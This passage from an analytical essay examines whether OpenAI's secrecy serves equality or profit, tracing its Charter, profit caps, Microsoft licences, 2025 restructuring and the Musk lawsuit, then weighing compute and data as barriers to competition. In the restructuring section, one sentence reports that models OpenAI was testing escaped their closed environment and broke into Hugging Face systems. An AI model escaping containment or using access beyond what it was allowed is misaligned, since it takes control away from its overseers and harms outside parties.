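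Secrecy also gives the most help to whichever company has the most work worth copying. OpenAI was the challenger when Karpathy worried about Google copying OpenAI's work. But on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models in the ranking that Mozilla cites were closed and the next four were open-weight, so the months of advantage from secrecy were going mainly to companies already ahead.

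## Whether a lab that keeps secrets passes the benefits on

By 2026 OpenAI was one of the companies that secrecy helps to stay ahead. It was worth $852 billion in May, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). It had withheld its methods and caught up with Google, in line with the equality argument, although Microsoft's money probably helped it more than secrecy did. The argument also depends on OpenAI spreading the gains, because otherwise secrecy has only added a second giant alongside Google.

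### What would make the promise credible

It is easy for a lab to promise to share when it has nothing to share yet, and it may change its mind once it has something worth keeping. To make the promise credible, it can accept a legal duty that someone else can enforce, limit what its investors may earn before anyone knows how much there will be to earn, and give outsiders the power to see what it is doing and stop it. It can also share in ways that people can check, through prices, payments and published methods.

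All of these can fail. A legal duty does little if only people who work for the lab can enforce it. A limit on profit may be too high to matter, or the lab may renegotiate it. Outside overseers need staff and access. Public sharing is the easiest to verify but the hardest to interpret, because a company that wants customers will also cut prices and give away samples.

### The Charter of 2018

Two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first, and that person can usually sue if the fiduciary doesn't. Humanity can't sue, so in practice enforcement depends on the state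 attorneys general who supervise charities.

When OpenAI released its Charter in 2018, it was publishing most of its research. It expected to publish less in future, giving "safety and security concerns" as the only reason, and promised to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Readers could therefore expect it to withhold dangerous results, but had no warning that it would also withhold results because they were valuable. OpenAI also raised the fear of concentrated power in the Charter, but did not connect it with publishing.

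OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it feared a late race with no time for precautions. The pledge would do little for equality, since it would combine two of the leading labs and let OpenAI decide which rivals were safety-conscious enough to help.

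OpenAI's official mission also changed. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, the lab said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Today the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it does not mention even distribution. A company could achieve that even if its shareholders benefited far more than everyone else.

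### A limit on profit

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors. OpenAI said it did this because it would need billions of dollars for computing, supercomputers and staff. It promised that the mission would come before profit, and it limited how much investors and employees could receive.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap would affect someone who put in $10 million only after the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the non-profit would get $500 million. Very few investments return 100 times the money, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. OpenAI said it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

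Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. OpenAI never published the full terms, so outsiders could not work out how much the public might receive.

The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents that put the Charter first, even if that meant losing their whole investment.

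This was the strongest commitment OpenAI has made, because OpenAI made it before much money was at stake. But the non-profit would receive its share only after everyone else had reached their limit, and until then it had little to spend. It reported expenses of $51 million for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019, according to the broadcaster WTOP. Expenses probably fell largely because staff had moved to the company.

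### GPT-3 and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would not do so if it conflicted with the mission. The licence fees were supposed to pay for building AGI.

In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through a programming interface, but did not release the weights. The company said that sales would pay for research, that it could respond more easily to misuse, and that the models were so expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have benefited from the weights. It hoped that hosted access would bring powerful AI to smaller businesses.

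That last reason seems to be the closest OpenAI has come to publicly defending secrecy on grounds of equality. It is a fair point about use, since a small firm could pay a few dollars for answers but could not have bought the machines to run GPT-3. However, it is a better reason for offering hosted access than for withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have offered hosted access and still released the weights.

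Three months later OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Everyone else could still use the interface, but Microsoft could also build the underlying model into its own products. The deal gave one of the richest companies in the world access to a model that OpenAI kept secret from all other outsiders, which fits a commercial motive better than a commitment to equality.

The best defence of the licence is that Microsoft was not the leader in AI, and that OpenAI could not have challenged Google without Microsoft's money and chips. The licence helped if the aim was to have two giants instead of one. It did not help university groups, which ended up behind three wealthy organisations.

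### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, runs to almost 100 pages but omits the model's size, the hardware, the compute, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the data. It attributes these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In its Charter, OpenAI had given only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, so competition was a new reason.

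Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. When he advised Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open, however, he had given safety as the reason.

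Competition could have meant Google, which was much richer than OpenAI, but it could equally have meant small start-ups. OpenAI hid the details from all of them, which proves little about its motive, because a lab can't publish for small rivals without large ones reading it too. Its later conduct is more informative. Google and several others soon had models at least as good as GPT-4, after which the secret could not have done much to hold back the largest companies. Yet OpenAI does not appear to have published the recipe, even when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. A lab that cared about equality would have had good reason to publish it by then, unless the recipe still revealed something about newer models.

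### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the non-profit, which would become an ordinary charity working on health, education and science. More than 30 people, including Nobel laureates and former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, as two signatories recall in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

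OpenAI dropped its profit caps. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong ones. He also said OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, to make AI widely available.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. If competition is strong, no company makes enormous profits, and a generous cap costs investors nothing. The public would have needed the caps most if one company had come to dominate. But a simpler structure may well have made it easier to raise money, and some of the later caps were much lower than 100 times.

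In exchange the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes several lawyers, sets this beside the old arrangement, in which the non-profit held roughly 2% and a right to everything above the caps. Which is better for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors and employees could have received at most $100 billion under the caps. (The figure is invented, and the example leaves out the old 2%.)

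| Total that the company ever pays its owners | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The public does better with a fixed share than under the caps if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and it gets the money sooner. It would have done better under the caps if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income, the situation the founders set up the non-profit to handle. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That could close some of the gap, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour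 speed when it ought to favour caution.

The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before they let the plan go ahead. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The Foundation appoints those directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

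These are real powers, but the people who hold them are not very independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. The critics could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee of earlier warning signs.

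The powers also concern safety much more than distributing benefits. The committee can stop a dangerous release, but no outsider has a comparable power to make OpenAI cut a price, publish a method or serve a poor country. If the directors neglected the mission in these ways, the Foundation could replace them, and an attorney general could act if the Foundation did not. That would be slow. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in a year, and they might do so because they think the directors put too much weight on the mission.

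The restructuring also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Those rights had previously excluded it, so the non-profit could have decided not to commercialise AGI at all. This extension may be the most important change for equality, because Microsoft, which already had more money and chips than almost anyone else, can now share in the technology that OpenAI was founded to keep from being controlled by a few.

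### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He alleged that the founders had agreed to make their technology open source, except where safety required otherwise, and not to keep it secret for commercial reasons. He argued that OpenAI had broken that agreement by hiding GPT-4's design, which effectively made the model Microsoft's property. He asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research public again.

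OpenAI replied in March 2024 that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and cited Sutskever's email of January 2016 and Musk's one-word answer. It later published messages from 2017 about Musk's plans for a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, he demanded a majority of the shares and full control, and the others refused because that would have gone against the mission. The emails are good evidence of what Musk knew and of his own ambitions, but they have less bearing on what OpenAI owed the public, which had not read them.

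Musk withdrew the first suit and brought another in federal court that August. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, only two claims remained when the trial began in April 2026. One was breach of charitable trust, which means diverting money given for a charitable purpose to another use, and the other was that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. The case had become mainly about the non-profit and less about whether OpenAI should publish its models.

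Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Explaining why the founders had resisted Musk, Altman testified that they had not thought AGI should be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents". That principle is just as awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive has so much influence.

On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the timing questions on the verdict form. The court therefore never decided what the founders had promised, or whether OpenAI had broken the promise.

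Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge thought he might struggle, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won the appeal, the judges would be ruling only on the deadline, and another court would still have to decide what OpenAI owed and to whom.

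### The principles of 2026

Altman published new principles in April 2026. In them he opposed the concentration of power in a few companies and acknowledged that OpenAI had become a much greater force in the world, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). He also defended OpenAI's huge spending on expansion.

OpenAI (2026) put "Democratization" first among the principles in its public policy agenda that June, and promised to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". Altman had used almost the same words in his 2015 draft of the launch announcement. The other principles concern empowerment, prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them repeats the Charter's pledge to help a rival, although the Charter is still on OpenAI's website and the attorneys general required the company to adopt it.

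OpenAI cites the free version of ChatGPT and the makeup of its user base as evidence of the company's commitment. As many women as men use ChatGPT, and more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. The income figure is weak evidence, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. More useful figures would be how many users live in poor countries and how often they reach the free version's limits.

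This is mostly democratisation of use, one of the four kinds of democratisation that Seger and colleagues distinguish. OpenAI has also proposed ways to spread profits. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* describes a public wealth fund that would take contributions from AI companies and pay Americans a share of the returns. The sum could be large, but a government would have to adopt the proposal, and the fund would leave out about 96% of the humanity that OpenAI's mission is to benefit.

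The principles do not go very far toward helping other people build AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. A critical article in Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI's 2026 proposals also include audits and broader access. The article concedes that OpenAI may have objected mainly to state-level regulation, and the company now supports a later Californian law on AI safety. But the public cluster would have given more people access to chips, and opposing it was an odd choice for a company worried about power being concentrated in a few hands.

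### What people have received

OpenAI's best argument is the number of people it reaches. By March 2024, hundreds of millions were using the free version of its AI every day. OpenAI also gave examples of its models' use in several countries. In Kenya and India, for instance, the organisation Digital Green used them to cut the cost of advising farmers to a hundredth of what it had been. OpenAI chose these examples itself, while it was facing a lawsuit. Still, the farmers could not have run a large model on their own machines, so publishing the weights would not have helped them directly.

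Prices have also fallen steeply. When GPT-4 came out, developers paid $30 per million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words. Sixteen months later, in July 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini, which cost 15 cents for the same amount, a 200-fold drop. OpenAI said the new model ranked above GPT-4 in a public comparison of chatbots. Prices fell partly because customers could switch to Google, Anthropic or an open-weight model. But OpenAI was a large part of that competition, and it spread benefits by helping to force down everyone's prices, whatever its motives were.

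The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over a year in curing diseases, helping workers, making society more resilient to AI and supporting communities, as part of a longer commitment of $25 billion. Divided among everyone alive, the stake would come to about $24 each and the year's spending to about 12 cents. But the Foundation doesn't plan to hand out cash, and a single cure could be worth far more than either amount to those who need it.

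Critics reply that the Foundation is spending too slowly. Its spending comes to about half a percent of its stake, while American law would require a private foundation to spend 5% a year. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The Foundation can't easily sell its shares because OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, which may excuse some of the delay. But Altman expects OpenAI to have something he would call AGI by the end of the year, which would leave little time for delay.

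A more basic complaint is that OpenAI sets the terms on which everyone else uses its models. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. People who had built habits or businesses around the old model could only complain, and after they did, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The Foundation is one of the company's largest owners, but roughly three-quarters of the company's value belongs to others, chiefly Microsoft, other investors and employees.

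Both sides are largely right because they mean different things by equality. OpenAI has made the use of AI more equal than it would be if only the rich could afford it. It has done much less to equalise income, and almost nothing to give the public a say in what the company does.

It is harder to judge whether secrecy was necessary for any of this. Revenue from closed models helps pay for the free version, and investors might not have put in billions if rivals could copy everything immediately. But DeepSeek publishes its weights and also offers a free chatbot. Its example weakens the claim that nobody can offer free access without keeping secrets, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have done the same in 2020, because DeepSeek has lower costs and could learn from what others had done.

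### Telling equality from profit

Free access and lower prices can't show why a lab keeps secrets, because both also attract customers. Decisions in which equality and profit conflict are better evidence.

| Decision | A lab that wants equality | A lab that wants profit | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have the secret | No company that is already far ahead | Whoever offers the best deal | Microsoft |
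| When to publish an old method | Once the richest rivals have it | Once it has no commercial value | Has apparently not published GPT-4's recipe |
| What to do with a profit cap as the company grows | Keep it | Loosen it | Removed the caps in 2025 |
| Whether to support public computing power | Yes | Only if it doesn't help rivals | Lobbied against a bill that included it |
| Where to offer the cheapest access | Where people can pay least | Where future customers are | Publishes too little to tell |

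On this record, profit explains OpenAI's secrecy better than a desire for equality does. Nearly every choice also has an innocent explanation, usually that OpenAI needed the money to compete with Google. But a company can always say that, because there is always a next model to pay for. The explanation would be credible only if OpenAI had said in advance when it would count itself as caught up and start to publish, which it has never done.

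The most useful evidence would be the lab's own records of each decision to withhold something. If equality was the reason, the records should show that someone asked who would gain most from publication, whether Google already had the method, and when the answer might change. If the discussion covered only revenue and competition, with large and small rivals treated alike, the reason was commercial. An auditor could read these records without revealing the secrets. The attorneys general require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and it had not yet produced the first by September 2026. That report would be a good place to list what OpenAI withheld that year and why.

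## The objection that compute and data decide who can compete

One objection to the whole debate is that if a few firms hold most of the compute and data, they will lead whether or not labs publish their methods. A model's capability depends on methods, compute and data. Publishing a method lets anyone copy it, but doesn't give them the chips to run it or the data that some companies won't share. Even if OpenAI published a list of everything it withheld, a university group could do little with it without the chips to try the methods.

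Some people who raise this objection think methods hardly matter, which would make both openness and secrecy irrelevant. Others accept that methods matter a great deal, but think everyone with enough chips will soon find or copy them, so that only chips separate the leaders from the rest. The toy model is closer to the second, more moderate view. In it, the lab's discovery doubled capability, but the small group stayed at least 100 times behind the giant whatever the lab did with the discovery.

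### Early warnings

In December 2015, people worried more about data than about chips. Higginbotham (2015), in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, called data "the lifeblood of AI" and said companies like Google, Facebook and Baidu never wanted to throw any away because it might be useful for training later. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI's researchers would get data from Tesla, that he would try to get them more from Y Combinator's start-ups, and that the internet had plenty of public datasets. He expected better hardware to matter in the long term, but said that "today that is not our primary focus".

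Altman was offering Tesla's data only to OpenAI's researchers. It might have helped OpenAI compete with Google, but it would not have helped others who had no carmaker to supply them with data.

Three months later Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Scott Alexander's warning about open AI with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He predicted that only a few institutions would have enough computing power for the first human-level AI. Those institutions would then pull further ahead, because a more intelligent system makes more money, which buys more intelligence. He therefore did not expect the many roughly equal AIs that OpenAI's founders hoped for, even if AI improved slowly.

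Yet Hibbard had started a petition for open-source AI. He wanted openness for oversight, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which could lie about its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. He also thought large AI projects would use too many resources to hide easily, so governments could find secret ones and stop them if the public insisted. So someone can believe that compute will concentrate AI and still have a good reason to publish.

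Hibbard's feedback loop does seem to operate, since revenue from today's models pays for the chips that train the next ones. But he expected it to hold back "late and weak entrants", and OpenAI was one.

### Sutskever changes his mind

At first OpenAI's chief researcher, Sutskever, thought good ideas mattered more than chips. In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long, since the problem didn't sound "super hard". Sutskever replied, in emails that OpenAI later published, that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote. He added that massive clusters of machines were well worth getting but "play a less important role". If he was right, a poorly funded lab could beat Google by hiring well, and it would have reason to keep its ideas secret.

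By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he told Musk and Brockman that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Previously, a large cluster could only run many experiments side by side, which he thought gave little advantage, so an academic lab could compete with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of GPUs (the graphics chips on which most AI runs) for one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

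Musk answered the next day that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's research group 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and put the cost at no more than $12 million for the machines and $5 million to $6 million to run them over the next year. He also had hopes for a new chip that someone outside OpenAI said he could build in two years. With enough of these chips, OpenAI would be on "almost equal footing with Google on compute".

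That phrase comes from an item on his to-do list that begins "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". In the next sentence he considered getting exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone. So equality with Google was a step toward beating it.

Sutskever had also come to think that ideas follow from hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of the problem if they wait longer. He believed people would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in that time. This belief weakens the equality argument more than the belief that methods don't matter, because if compute produces methods, the company with the most compute will soon discover whatever a small lab is hiding.

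### What a training run costs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations it takes to train a language model:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in that part count. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

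Suppose an Nvidia H100-class chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research experiment | 10^19 | 7 | $14 | 52 minutes |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 | $117,000 | 10 months |
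| Large model | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 99 years |
| Very large model | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 990 years |

A university group with a single eight-chip server could train the seven-billion-parameter model in most of a year if it used the server for nothing else. The largest run would take the same server about 1,000 years. With 100,000 chips, that run would take a month, but the group would need $139 million and a provider willing to rent it the chips.

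These sums leave out staff, data, failures and the experiments a lab uses to decide which run to attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs. That compute therefore cost more than double the final runs alone, excluding the cost of serving customers.

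### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most of any company, thanks to chips of its own design, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting other chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the work.

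Several leading labs rent computing power, so what they use differs from what they own. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under a million, and Musk's SpaceXAI about 600,000. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI.

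OpenAI has therefore reached roughly the footing with Google's lab that Sutskever wanted in 2017. But it got there by raising money and renting chips, and it depends on the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Google thus rents chips to one of its closest competitors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion. At that price, buying the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion.

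Universities have lost their near equality with industry in compute. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that academia had until very recently had the same effective compute as industry. OpenAI then had 600 GPUs, 75 times as many as a group with eight. By the end of 2025, it had nearly 218,000 times as much compute as a group with eight H100s. OpenAI's rise to Google's level left the groups with the least compute further behind, as secrecy did in the toy model.

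Even so, the leading labs don't use all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is already in use for other tasks, such as choosing which advertisements people see. But a newcomer with money can rent compute, which suggests that newcomers mainly lack money. That may change, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

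### Free software, paid chips

Widder, Whittaker and West, three critics of the technology industry, made the most developed version of the objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They examined what it takes to build and run a large AI system, and which parts can be made open. A few projects share nearly everything, but people outside the big companies still cannot usually build a comparable system from scratch or run one for a large public, because compute, prepared data and labour remain expensive. The three critics concluded that openness is necessary for a level playing field in AI but far from sufficient.

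They emphasize the cost of running models, which people who download model weights tend to forget. They cite rough estimates that ChatGPT used more compute every week than OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4, and that Microsoft would have to spend $4 billion on infrastructure to add ChatGPT to its search engine. These estimates come from industry analysts and may be far off, but OpenAI's own reported figures imply that about half its compute in 2025 was used to answer users.

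Widder and colleagues also explain why rich companies give software away. Google released TensorFlow, a set of tools for building AI models, in 2015, and designed it to work smoothly with the chips it rents out. Meta similarly gave away PyTorch, which lets it easily adopt what outsiders build. In Teece's terms, the owner of a scarce complementary asset gains when the thing it complements is free. This would explain why some of the most vocal supporters of exempting open AI from regulation were the companies it was supposed to challenge. In the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported, more than a hundred companies publicly supported open-weight AI, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, all three of which make money when more people run models.

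The paper dates from August 2023, and its claim about running models at scale has held up better than its claim about building them. DeepSeek, which is not one of the tech giants, trained a leading reasoning model for a few million dollars in computing costs, although it also employs a large team. The argument also does not support secrecy. If openness is necessary but not sufficient for outsiders to compete, a lab that withholds its methods deprives them of something they need without easing their shortage of chips.

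### Data as a barrier

Some data is hard to get at any price. A company with hundreds of millions of users learns what they ask, which answers they accept and where its product fails, and a lab without users can't collect that. Nobody can scrape Tesla's driving records from the internet either. Higginbotham was right about this kind of data. But language models learned mostly from public text, at least at first, so two students could rebuild GPT-2's training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

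Website owners have since realized that their text is valuable and begun to restrict access to it. Reddit now charges AI companies for its posts, and in 2024 it agreed a deal with Google reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Other sites block the programs that collect pages. Companies that gathered text before these restrictions still have it, while newcomers must pay or do without. The largest companies can easily afford $60 million, which is less than half the cost of the largest run in the table, but a university group could not afford that or the chips.

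Open data is the main answer to the problem. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a new copy of much of the web every month, and the Pile, a public dataset from the research group EleutherAI, combines 22 smaller collections. Widder and colleagues point out that neither is ready to use. Meta's first LLaMA model drew on seven datasets in carefully chosen proportions. The volunteers behind BLOOM combined 498 and filtered out spam and computer code, partly by hand. Companies also pay people, usually badly, to label examples.

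Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this preparation matters by training models with different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. All the data was public, so small groups could have had the whole gain. The experiments were small, at no more than 10^19 operations, and the tests were fairly easy, so the proportions could differ for a large model. Still, much of what people call a data advantage seems to be knowledge of how to choose and clean text, and a lab can publish that or hide it, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-2.

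Labs have recently begun to use compute to make data. A model can write text for the next model to learn from, or practise on tasks that a program scores. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this kind of practice, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anyone can read about the technique, but the environments take staff to design and chips to run, so in this respect the shortage of data is becoming a shortage of compute.

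Some critics of open data make the equality argument in almost the same words. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that Widder and colleagues quote, is wary of simply giving away its data because most indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology. Richer outsiders would gain instead, which Te Hiku compares to colonisation. It therefore shares its data under a licence based on Māori principles of guardianship. Te Hiku's case for withholding is more convincing than OpenAI's because the data is about the people who want to protect it, and a rival can't discover it independently.

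### Falling prices

If AI is becoming much cheaper, a shortage of chips would matter less every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, getting 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

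The fall in prices greatly helps people who want to use AI but does little for those who want to build it, because the figures measure the price of getting answers from a model, not of training one. The price of a new level of performance drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year after two years, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until others match them. A reader asked whether investors were paying for some of the fall, since AI companies have made large losses. Roodman and Bye do not settle that in their summary.

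Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for training falls vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier result that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, it puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. One commenter objected that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that were easy to improve on quickly because their makers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

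The choice of rate makes a large difference. After two years, a capability that first took a $139 million run would cost about $15 million to reproduce at threefold a year, $540,000 at 16-fold and $39,000 at 60-fold. A start-up could pay $15 million, and a university department could pay $39,000. At any of these rates, they would get a model that was two years old. That is enough for a hospital that needs scans read, but it doesn't let anyone compete with Google, which would have spent those two years using the same improvements on far more chips.

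### If methods matter that much

The most direct challenge to the objection came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published previously secret measurements of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

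He gave examples from before and after the move to reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 after pre-training, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Better reinforcement learning made the difference. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so these examples don't prove that ideas matter more than chips.

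Anthropic has had less compute than OpenAI, so it may like the idea that cleverness matters more than compute, but it also acts as though it believes this. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the removals as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It would have no need to withhold such information if it thought compute alone decided who could compete.

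The cost calculation shows why secrecy matters again. At the assumed prices, 10^26 operations cost at most $139 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. (Sutskever thought in 2017 that that sum would buy all the hardware needed for AGI.) One such training run would be less than 2% of that quarter's bill. The rest has to cover serving users and, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that make compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

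An outsider with the finished recipe could skip many of those experiments. It would still need $139 million and people who understood the recipe, but a medium-sized company or a government could manage that, and could not manage $10 billion a quarter. The more a lab spends on finding methods, the more it gives away by publishing them. Enormous research budgets therefore make secrecy more valuable to the companies that can afford them, and the objection is wrong to suppose that they make publication futile.

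Discovering a good method can be cheap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Developing FlashAttention, which makes Transformers run faster, took about 6 × 10^20 operations. By the assumptions above, that is 430 chip-hours, or less than $900. Developing ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware about 20 times as powerful as FlashAttention did.

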